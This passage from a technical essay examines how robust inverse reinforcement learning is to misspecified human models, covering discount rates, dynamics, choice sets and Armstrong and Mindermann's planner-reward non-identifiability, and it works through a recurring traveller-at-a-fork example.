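Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Theorem 3 for measuring distance in θ, which isn't the same thing as harm. Two reward functions can be far apart and rank every policy identically, as 0.1 and 1 do on the lever, or very close and rank them in opposite orders, as −0.001 and 0.001 do. The criticism is correct, although the second case is less alarming than it sounds. If the reward is linear in θ, a machine that optimises the wrong estimate in the same environment loses at most the distance between the two parameters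 times a constant that depends on the features. On the lever that constant is 1, and a machine that confuses −0.001 with 0.001 loses at most 0.001. That may still be everything at stake for a person with such weak preferences, which is a reason to prefer a measure that adjusts for scale.

### Which models meet the condition?

Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition that is left mostly unexamined", and note that Hong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether to expect it under typical circumstances. The condition is clearer for one common family of models.

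In the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model with a linear reward, each action earns a weighted sum of known features, and θ is the list of weights. Gleave and Toyer show that the average log-likelihood of complete demonstrations then equals the demonstrator's expected reward under θ, minus the "soft value" of the starting state, plus a constant. The soft value is the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonuses. The expected reward is a straight line in θ, and the soft value is a maximum over straight lines, one for each policy, so it is convex. The average log-likelihood is therefore concave however the demonstrator behaves. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for linear rewards and notes that any point where the learner's search comes to rest is then a global optimum.

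This helps because the repaired proof needs only the average loss to be strongly convex, while Hong and colleagues impose their condition on each action. In the grid, if the camera covers all nine squares, the learner sees whole walks. The average loss then has a c of about 1, even though the step to the right, taken alone, still violates log-concavity. The deviation of 0.000005 nats that flipped the estimate from 1 to −1 can now shift it by at most about 0.003.

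The argument requires complete demonstrations and a learner that knows the true dynamics. Gleave and Toyer caution that when actions have random outcomes, a finite set of demonstrations won't match the environment's probabilities exactly, so their identity becomes an approximation. The plain Boltzmann-rational model has no equivalent identity for multi-step problems, because its values leave out the entropy bonuses that make the terms cancel. Theorem 3 requires the curve to be concave and to bend in every direction, which concavity alone doesn't guarantee.

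Strong log-concavity often fails. At the fork, the town's worth has no effect on the traveller's choices, so if the learner has to estimate it, the likelihood is flat in that direction and c is zero. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the likelihood's curvature as the amount of information an environment provides about the reward. They find zero curvature along two kinds of change, potential shaping and changes to rewards in unreachable states, and more demonstrations in the same environment don't help with either. This is the more serious form of Skalse and Abate's further complaint that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward. Strong log-concavity always fails for a learner that allows every possible reward function, because some of those functions differ only by shaping.

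Villin and colleagues restrict the estimate to the directions that each environment can reveal, and choose environments to cover the directions that matter. In their experiments, choosing environments this way produced equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. Their guarantee also covers finite data, where the loss from acting on the learned reward is at most a sampling term plus a constant multiple of the demonstrator's own shortfall from optimal behaviour. The sampling term shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but more demonstrations never remove the second term.

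If the demonstrator differs from the learner's assumptions only in being more or less random, the effect is the same as rescaling the reward. The shortfall then grows with the square of the mismatch. Misjudging the randomness by 10% causes a shortfall of at most 1% of a quantity fixed by the task, and misjudging it by 20% causes one of at most 4%. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it still causes some shortfall because Villin and colleagues count entropy bonuses as part of the value.

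Their result measures the loss directly, which answers the objection about distances, but it covers fewer demonstrators. They assume that some allowed reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, in every environment. This includes a person who acts as if θ were slightly different from its true value, but not the person with the spike. The assumption largely presupposes that the deviation is harmless, whereas Theorem 3 starts from behaviour and derives a limit on the error in the reward.

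### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether reward inference improves as the human model does. The discrete experiments used three 8×4 gridworlds. The simulated demonstrators either had false beliefs about what their actions would do or were myopic, giving too much weight to the near future. Corollaries 4 and 5 of the paper apply the theorem to these kinds of bias.

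The continuous experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft safely. Some demonstrators again had false beliefs about the dynamics. Others were only half-trained, so they resembled a person still learning to play. For the human-data test, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the play of 10 people and used it as the demonstrator.

They plot the results as curves and conclude that both the simulated and the human data support the theory, because a smaller divergence between the model and the demonstrator went with a smaller error in the reward. This is evidence that the biases they chose, which are realistic, don't behave like the spike.

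It is weaker evidence for the bound itself. When a researcher increases a single bias from zero, both the divergence and the error start at zero and will usually rise together, whether or not a general bound exists. Such a curve doesn't show how much larger the error would be for a different demonstrator with the same divergence. In the lever example, the first two rows of the table have the same divergence, but their squared errors differ by a factor of about 15,000. None of the experiments searched for the most misleading deviation of a given size, so they show the effects of some biases, and only the theorem addresses the worst case.

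Each experiment also inferred just one parameter, so the likelihood had to curve in only one direction, and researchers naturally pick a parameter that affects behaviour. The flat directions that make c zero appear when a learner has to estimate many rewards at once, as it would for a person whose wants nobody has already described with a single parameter.

The imitation step may also have made the human data easier to learn from. Calculating a KL divergence requires the probability of every action in each state, but recordings of play contain only the actions people took. A trained imitator estimates the missing probabilities, but it tends to smooth over rare or abrupt habits, and it combines 10 people's play into one policy. If one player had a narrow quirk like the spike, the imitator would probably have removed it before the learner received any data.

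## What if the demonstrator's discount rate, beliefs or options are slightly misjudged?

Theorem 3 bounds the error in terms of a divergence, but nobody who builds a learner chooses a divergence. They choose a discount factor, a description of what each action leads to, and a list of the options open to the person, and any of these can be slightly wrong. At the fork, small mistakes in the first two do modest damage:

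| What the learner misjudges | Valley trips | Inferred storm penalty (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 10 |
| The traveller's discount factor is 0.89, not 0.90 | 71% | 9 |
| The traveller puts the odds of a storm at 9%, not 10% | 69% | 8 |

Hong and colleagues prove two corollaries that extend this pattern to any finite problem. They assume that the person follows the MCE model, but with a biased discount factor or biased beliefs. Let n be the number of actions and R the largest reward in absolute value. Corollary 5 states that if the learner assumes a discount of γ₁ and the person's is γ₂, the divergence is at most

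2nR / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) × |γ₁ − γ₂|.

Corollary 4 gives the equivalent bound for mistaken beliefs, 2nR / (1 − γ)² × Δ. Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the believed and actual probabilities of an action's results, for the action where that sum is largest. If the demonstrator believes the chance of a storm is 9% when it is actually 10%, the probabilities of a storm and of no storm are each off by 0.01, so Δ is 0.02. In both corollaries, the bound shrinks to zero as the mistake does, and by Theorem 3 the bound on the error in the reward does too.

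Skalse and Abate prove a seemingly opposite result for a wrong discount rate (Theorem 4) and for wrong dynamics, the probabilities that link actions to results (Theorem 5). However small the mistake, no learner based on a standard human model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. That distance ranges from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders, and it is about 0.5 for almost any two unrelated rewards. Theorem 4 requires only that actions affect what happens next.

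The result contradicted Skalse and Abate's own earlier expectation. In 2023, they showed that a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics can prevent the learner from recovering exactly the right ranking, but they presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct ranking.

### A loan and a course of study

Skalse and Abate explain Theorem 4 with three states: a start, a halfway stop and a destination. A person can go straight to the destination or visit the stop first. Take any reward function, add 950 for reaching the stop, and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount of 0.95, the later loss counts as 950 at the start, so the two changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. This is potential shaping, and a learner that assumes 0.95 cannot detect it. At 0.96, the later loss counts as 960, so the route through the stop loses 10 in value and becomes worse than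 the direct route if it was previously better by less than 10.

The change in value equals the difference between the discounts times the shifted reward. With a discount of 0.951, the shifted reward would have to be 10,000 to produce the same effect.

Many ordinary choices involve large sums that nearly cancel over time. Suppose someone can take a loan that pays 950 now and costs 1,000 next year, or a course of study that takes effort worth 950 now and pays 1,000 next year. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 would be indifferent to both and behave the same way towards each, even though their rewards are exactly opposite. With a factor of 0.96, the loan is worth −10 and the course +10.

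The proof of Theorem 4 relies on pairs like this. It involves the learner's discount, the person's discount, and the discount used to judge whether the inferred reward is right. Since the first two differ, at least one of them differs from the third:

- If the learner's differs, some pair of opposite rewards predicts the same behaviour under the learner's model, so the learner can pick the wrong one. This would happen even if the learner had the person's discount right.
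- If the person's differs, two people whose rewards are opposite, by the judge's discount, behave identically. The learner has to give the same answer for both, and the triangle inequality puts that answer at least 0.5 from one of them.

The theorem describes an ambiguity that appears as soon as two discounts differ, so its result doesn't depend on the size of the difference. STARC distance also ignores scale, so a loan of 95 cents, with one cent at stake, counts as much as a loan of 950. But if the sums are fixed, a smaller mistake causes a smaller loss. At 0.955, the original loan is worth −5 instead of −10.

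The theorem doesn't cover the case where errors in the discount and the learned reward cancel. Under the Boltzmann model, choice probabilities determine the gaps in value between actions. If the learner can reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, its reward and wrong discount together give the same gaps as the true reward and the person's discount. A machine that plans with that same wrong discount in the same environment will therefore choose what the person would rank highest. At the fork, a penalty of 9 with a discount of 0.90 gives a gap of 0.9, and so does a penalty of 10 with a discount of 0.89. The machine also reproduces the person's impatience, which is a drawback if the impatience was a bias. The errors no longer cancel once someone corrects the discount or moves the machine to another environment.

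### Steering on a slippery floor

Theorem 5 has a similar explanation. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent on a grid can try to move up, down, left or right, and if it leaves one edge it reappears at the opposite edge. On a dry floor it moves as intended. On a slippery floor it may also drift diagonally, so an attempt to go right is equally likely to take it right, up-right or down-right.

Two reward functions with the property they describe are:

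| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B. Under both, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. No amount of data from the slippery floor can therefore distinguish A from B, although on the dry floor A rewards going right and B rewards going left.

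That difference in dynamics is large, but the theorem also covers small ones if the rewards are extreme enough. At the fork, suppose that reaching the town over the pass is worth −3 and being caught in the storm is worth 107. With storms on 10% of crossings, the pass is still worth 8, so the traveller behaves as before. With storms on 11%, the pass is worth 9.1, which beats the valley's 9. Under the original rewards, the same change would have lowered the pass's value to 7.8. A one-percentage-point error in the odds of a storm can therefore reverse the ranking of the two routes, but only if the learner considers it plausible that the traveller dislikes reaching the town over the pass and strongly likes being caught in a storm.

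### Why both results hold

The two papers allow different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting parameter and treat identifiability and misspecification as separate issues. In the table at the start of this section, the learner knows everything except the storm penalty, so it cannot add 950 at the inn and subtract 1,000 afterwards. Skalse and Abate let the learner consider every possible reward function, so c in Theorem 3 is zero and a bound on the divergence implies nothing about the reward.

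A learner can avoid the counterexamples by considering only a set of rewards that excludes such pairs. Skalse and Abate suggest this but warn that the set must still contain the true reward. The common restriction to rewards that depend only on the state and the action isn't enough. Skalse and Abate show in their 2023 paper that shaping is still possible under this restriction once the shaping terms are averaged over an action's possible results, and those averages depend on the dynamics.

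They also suggest rewarding only a single transition, a restriction that does remove the pairs for a wrong discount. They explain that the discount then no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true when each action has only one possible result, but not in general. If the pass and the valley both led to a gate, and only the step from the gate into the town earned a reward, a patient traveller would still prefer the safe valley and an impatient one the quicker pass.

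Restricting the rewards is an assumption about people, and Theorems 4 and 5 show how much robustness depends on it. The theorems don't show that typical inferences fail. As Skalse and Abate point out, a single bad pair of rewards violates their definition of robustness, even if the learner would do well for most people. They suggest a probabilistic version, in which the true reward is likely to be simple and the learner is biased toward simple rewards.

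Even where the corollaries apply, the guarantee they give can be too weak to use. In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues used for their experiments, there are five actions, the goal is worth 3 and the discount is 0.98. If the person's discount is 0.97, Corollary 5 gives

2 × 5 × 3 / (0.02 × 0.03) × 0.01 = 500 nats.

No behaviour could be that far from the model. With rewards between −3 and 3, a learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.98 gives every action a probability of at least about e⁻³⁰², so the divergence cannot exceed about 302 nats. The bound would fall to 0.12 nats, the divergence of the traveller who split 50–50, only if the error in the discount rate were under two millionths.

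The factor for the number of actions is unnecessary. Raising the value of every action equally doesn't affect behaviour, so only the spread of the errors in value matters. A calculation based on the spread gives 100 nats, which is still far too large to be useful, mainly because of the two factors of 1 − γ in the denominator. These allow for a small mistake at every step of a very long future.

At the fork, the same corollary bounds the divergence at 36 nats for a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.90, while the actual divergence is about 0.001. If the learner allows storm penalties from 0 to 10, Theorem 3 turns those 36 nats into a bound of about 190 on the error in the penalty, when the actual error is 1. For small mistakes, the divergence shrinks with the square of the mistake, but the bound shrinks only linearly. The corollaries therefore establish that the error vanishes with the mistake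 in a narrow reward family, but a builder deciding how accurately to measure someone's discount would learn more from simulating the particular problem. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates span a fairly wide range, so the mistake may not be small.

### A wrong temperature, and a demonstrator who never errs

A wrong β, also called the temperature, only rescales the inferred rewards, so it leaves the ranking intact. Skalse and Abate prove this for a β that is wrong by any factor, and for one that depends on the person's reward function. The same is true of the weight α in the MCE model. Skalse and Abate also prove that no other misspecification leaves the full ranking intact for every reward function.

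The result applies to the ranking in the environment where the person acted. At the fork, a traveller with β = 2 takes the valley 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1, and is told that the town is worth 10, infers a storm penalty of 20. It still correctly ranks the valley first. But if a landslide makes the valley route take four days, the valley is worth 7.29, less than the pass's true value of 8. The learner values the pass at 7, so it wrongly recommends the valley.

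A person might also be careful at some decisions and careless at others, which no single β can describe. A Boltzmann learner may then get the person's full ranking of policies wrong. Skalse and Abate show that it still finds the optimal policies, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, and that the learner uses the correct discount rate and dynamics.

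The optimality model has no such tolerance. A learner based on it treats any action the person takes as one of the best. If the traveller crosses the pass once in a hundred trips, the learner infers that the two routes are equally good and the storm carries no penalty. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper proves that this model is not robust to any misspecification, even if the only aim is to recover the optimal policies. Their later paper explains that ambiguity remains even with a perfect demonstrator because a finite environment has finitely many sets of optimal actions but infinitely many rankings of policies.

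### Options the person never had

A learner can have the right discount rate, dynamics and temperature and still be wrong about what the demonstrator could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A learner that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

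Their learner applies the Boltzmann formula to whole routes, comparing the chosen route with every route on a list of those it assumes the person could have taken. If the person chooses a route that isn't on the list, the mistake is easy to detect, and they recommend that the learner fall back on some safe behaviour. They therefore study the cases where the chosen route is on the list, and sort them by how the list overlaps with the person's actual options and by whether the person had access to the best route in either set.

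The experiment covered five classes on four 20×20 grids containing lava and a goal, with 24 pairs of route lists per class. A simulated person always picked the best route on their own list. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a learner that has the correct list, so negative regret means the mistaken list happened to help.

| Class | Learner's list | Best option is on | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
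| A1 | Part of the person's | Both lists | 0.04 |
| A2 | The person's plus others | Both lists | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the person's | Both lists | −0.001 |
| B2 | The person's plus others | Learner's only | 0.23 |
| B3 | Overlaps with the person's | Learner's only | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes about the list didn't change what the machine did.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cause no regret on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two lists. If the learner loses reward by assuming the first list when the second is correct, it gains the same amount by assuming the second when the first is correct, so the expected regret is zero if both cases are equally likely. Swapping the lists turns an A1 case into an A2 case, so the regrets of those two classes cancel, although A1 alone is slightly harmful.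 Swapping the lists in an A3 case produces another A3 case, so regret within that class should average to zero, which fits the measured regret of −0.001.

In class B3, regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. A few extreme cases account for much of B3's average of 2.06. The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list of available options. In one example, a person who dislikes both lava and delay has only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list also includes several shorter routes with less lava that the person couldn't take, so it infers that the person likes lava and long routes.

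The same thing can happen at the fork. Suppose a flood has closed the valley, and the traveller's real options are the pass and a dangerous goat track that the learner doesn't know about. The traveller always takes the pass. Because the learner assumes the valley is open, it can explain this choice only by inferring that the traveller enjoys storms. The learner's map is only slightly wrong, but its predictions of behaviour are far off, since a traveller who always takes the pass is 1.3 nats from the model. This is therefore not a case of a tiny divergence causing a large error.

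Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards long lists, which make A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The advice is reasonable for avoiding B3, but their own realistic examples show its limits. The peanut learner has a longer list than the shopper. In another experiment, the learner also has a longer list than the person, who considers only routes that end at the goal. That person walks through lava because they never consider a route that avoids it and stops elsewhere, and the regret is 0.67. Both examples appear to belong to B2, which long lists don't prevent. The proof that B2 avoids the worst inferences also requires the person to have at least two options, and the shopper had one. The averages in the table depend on sampling lists at random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, so they don't show how often real people would fall into each class.

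### A learner built for different dynamics

Sometimes the demonstrator has no false beliefs but acts in different conditions from the machine. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in a car that handles differently. Their learner observes how much discounted time the expert spends in each state and looks for the most random policy that reproduces those shares under its own dynamics. There may be no such policy, because the learner's car may be unable to follow the expert's path. The paper gives an exact algebraic test for whether such a policy exists.

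They compare this learner with one whose expert drove the learner's own car. The difference in true reward is at most

γR / (1 − γ)² × d,

where d measures the gap between the two sets of dynamics in the same way as Δ in Corollary 4. They prove that the bound is tight, so no smaller constant would work in general. With a discount of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a one-point error in a transition with two outcomes, the loss is at most 1.8, while total rewards can range over 20. With a discount of 0.98 it is at most 49 out of a range of 100.

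This is consistent with Theorem 5, which bounds a policy's performance, not the accuracy of a reward function. Viano and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state, so a policy that spends roughly the right share of time in each state earns roughly the right total reward, whatever reward function the learner used to find it. The learner could therefore perform well even if its reward function would lead to bad policies under other dynamics.

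Viano and colleagues also designed a learner to handle mismatched dynamics. It looks for a policy that matches the share of time the expert spends in each state, under the least favourable dynamics in a set around the learner's own. Each member of the set mixes the learner's dynamics, with weight α, with any other dynamics, with weight 1 − α. The learner searches by playing a game against an opponent, which doesn't require access to the expert's environment. On both finite and continuous problems, they found that this learner performed more stably under mismatched dynamics than the standard maximum causal entropy (MCE) learner.

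The paper equates the set with all dynamics within a distance of 2(1 − α) of the learner's, but the set is smaller than that and protects the learner less evenly. If the learner assumes a 10% chance of a storm in the pass and α is 0.9, the set allows chances from 9% to 19%, while the distance would allow 0% to 20%. The learner is therefore prepared for an expert who faced storms more often than the learner assumes, but hardly at all for one who faced them less often.

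## Can the learner discover the demonstrator's bias from the data?

The learners so far have mostly assumed a fixed rule for how a person turns wants into choices. Since a wrong rule can distort the learned reward, a learner might instead try to estimate the rule from the data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule a planner and prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward.

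Even if the learner knows the environment exactly and knows what the person does in every state, so that further observation would add nothing, every reward function fits the data. For each one, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour.

### One habit, four explanations

At the fork, the traveller takes the valley 73% of the time. All of these pairs predict exactly that:

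| Planner | Reward | Route a machine would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | Town 10, storm −10 | Valley |
| Anti-rational, β = −1 | Town −10, storm 10 | Pass |
| Ignores rewards and takes the valley 73% of the time | Zero everywhere | Either |
| Considers only the next reward, β = 1 | 1 for setting out through the valley | Valley |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last two degenerate, meaning that one half of the pair accounts for all of the person's behaviour and the other half is trivial. The negative of the last row is a third degenerate pair. Its traveller gets −1 for setting out through the valley and tends to choose the worse option.

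The explanation in the second row is the most harmful. It describes a traveller who hates the town, enjoys storms and usually picks the worse route. A machine that acted on it would take the pass, and the original traveller would lose 1 point per trip, the largest loss possible at the fork.

The ambiguity is much smaller when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then identifies the reward up to potential shaping, and that observing the person under other conditions can reduce the remaining ambiguity. Other conditions don't help rule out the second row, however. If storms became three times as common, the pass would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to the rational traveller, and the valley would still be worth 9. With that gap of 5, both the rational and the anti-rational traveller would take the valley 99.3% of the time.

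A machine can't avoid the problem by compromising either. For any policy, the regret under a reward function plus the regret under its negative equals the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two regrets is half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. At the fork, a machine that flips a coin loses half a point whichever reward is true, and a machine that favours one route risks losing more.

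### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.
2. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy. That is one short instruction, so the policy takes hardly more code to describe than the pair.
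3. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes another short instruction or two, such as "ignore the reward and do this".
4. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

The anti-rational pair also adds little complexity, since it needs only a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the outcome. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't change it either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but similar ones could divide the information between the two in any proportion, including equally.

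Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the planner-reward pair people would recognise as true is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of the behaviour doesn't contain the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. If human behaviour does come from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain that pair. The true pair could then be a few bits shorter than its rivals, and under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability with each extra bit, a ten-bit advantage would make it about 1,000 times as probable.

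That objection is much weaker against the anti-rational pair. The true pair would be shorter by two minus signs at most, and the size of that difference depends on the programming language, so it seems unwise to use it to decide whether a person likes or hates storms.

### What would decide

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. One example is "People are usually fairly good at getting what they want", which rules out the anti-rational traveller. Another is "This person wants to reach the town". People must already share some such assumptions, since they routinely judge each other irrational and often agree on those judgements.

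Opposite rewards can explain the same behavior even with planners less strange than the anti-rational one. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that he doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he does. She is rational either way, given her beliefs about his cards.

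An observer could distinguish the two explanations by reading the steps of Alice's reasoning, if the observer could tell what each step represented. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also distinguish them, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who draw conclusions from such evidence already rely on many normative assumptions.

### The price of suspicion

A builder worried about deception might let the learner consider that people may act against what they want. The fork example shows the drawback. Suppose the town is worth 10 and travellers either hate storms (−10) or enjoy them (+10), with equal probability. Honest storm-haters take the valley 73% of the time and honest storm-lovers 27%. Dishonest travellers choose at the opposite type's rates.

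The learner sees 73 valley trips out of 100. Its conclusion depends on the share of travellers it believes to be dishonest:

| Believed share of dishonest travellers | Odds that this traveller hates storms |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 10²⁰ to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | Even |

In the last two rows, a million more trips would not change the odds. The learner can establish the traveller's habit from the data, but it can infer what the traveller wants from that habit only by assuming what share of travellers are dishonest.

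If the learner allows every planner and has no reason to prefer any, the trips provide no evidence about the storm penalty. With β fixed at 1, a penalty of about 10 fitted the 100 trips best. With a free choice of planner, every penalty fits them equally well, so the learner can't learn the penalty even from an honest traveller, though a deceptive one can't mislead it either.

If the learner considers every possible reward, a fixed planner can fit biased behaviour with the wrong reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under the maximum-entropy model, any policy that gives every action some probability has a reward that explains it, though not necessarily the person's own. So if a traveller hides a fear of storms by splitting their choices 50–50, their behaviour is not evidence against the model.

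### Learning the planner in 2019

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner could infer a demonstrator's bias from a few assumptions, using the neural networks of the time. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This makes it hard for a simple planner to memorise the behaviour, because it has to fit thousands of environments, but it doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

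The planner was a value iteration network, which contains a rough version of the standard planning calculation. Because the network is differentiable, the learner can compute how a small change in its weights or in the reward would alter the predicted behaviour, and adjust either to match the demonstrations. One method trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. The other first trained it on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 biased ones.

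The demonstrators were simulated agents on random 14×14 grids. One was optimal and one was myopic. An overconfident one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and an underconfident one underestimated it. The last two overweighted immediate rewards. The naive one gave in to temptations along the way, while the sophisticated one took detours to avoid them. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The scores below, averaged from the paper's full results, show what percentage of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward.

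| Learner | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network that starts from optimality and adapts | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner that models an optimal person | 96 | 48 |

Learning the bias helped, since both adaptive networks did better on average than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network to plan. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Their conclusion holds for the noise-free demonstrators, but for the noisy ones, the exact planner's mistaken assumption did far more damage than the network's imprecision.

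Their most telling result came from a version that adjusted the planner and the rewards together without first training on optimal policies. It predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids better than any other version, with 72% accuracy compared with 64% for the one that started from optimality. Yet its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, and this score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the planner had learned to reproduce the behaviour independently of the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this, so accurate prediction is poor evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

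### Learning from known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. On the 2019 grids, this matched or beat the method that Shah and colleagues trained on known rewards, for every type of demonstrator.

They prove that with enough training tasks, the prediction converges to the average reward among people who behave in the observed way. A machine that optimises this average does as well as possible given that behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that it fits the training data perfectly, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. In the fork example, where 10% of travellers are dishonest, the learner would infer a storm penalty of 0.9 × 10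 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from a traveller's habit of taking the valley 73% of the time.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robot arms, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one experiment, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A machine trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. The imitation methods they compared made no progress. However, the method can need a lot of data. On a similar task where the demonstrator circled the wrong spot, the machine closed 78% of the distance with the full data and 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labels each.

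Some demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The learner could correct for this because it could use the known rewards to work out how the movement related to the goal. It could also infer the goal from a demonstrator who consistently misled it on purpose, provided that the training data already included such deception.

The learner has no such protection against a person who is honest in training and deceptive later. If the share of dishonest travellers rose from 10% to 60%, the learner would still infer a penalty of 8 from the same habit, although most travellers with that habit would now enjoy storms. The planner that Shah and colleagues trained on known rewards would fail for the same reason. A builder could keep testing people on tasks with known rewards, but would catch a deceiver only if that person couldn't tell those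 tasks from the others.

### Bounding how badly people perform

The learner in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) needs an upper bound on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour, but it doesn't need known rewards or a model of the planner. It keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

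Suppose the builder knows that a traveller who takes the valley 73% of the time loses at most 0.27 points per trip on average. If the storm penalty is L, taking the pass on the other 27% of trips loses an average of 0.027 × L points over all trips, so L is at most 10. If the traveller enjoys storms, L is negative and the valley trips are the mistakes, so the same bound means L is at least −3.7. A second traveller with the same wants takes the valley 90% of the time and loses at most 0.1 points per trip. Together, the two bounds put L between −1.1 and 10, even though neither traveller is optimal.

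If the bounds are correct, the true reward stays in the set, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the most the truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward in the set. At the fork, this error is 0.11 points. They prove that the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the bounds are tight. The error can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, as long as each seriously wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator over their bound.

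They tested the second case on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the behaviour that was optimal under the chosen reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, with rewards between 0 and 1. A maximum-entropy learner's loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

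The bounds serve the same purpose as a human model in other methods. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that builders may not know these bounds, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

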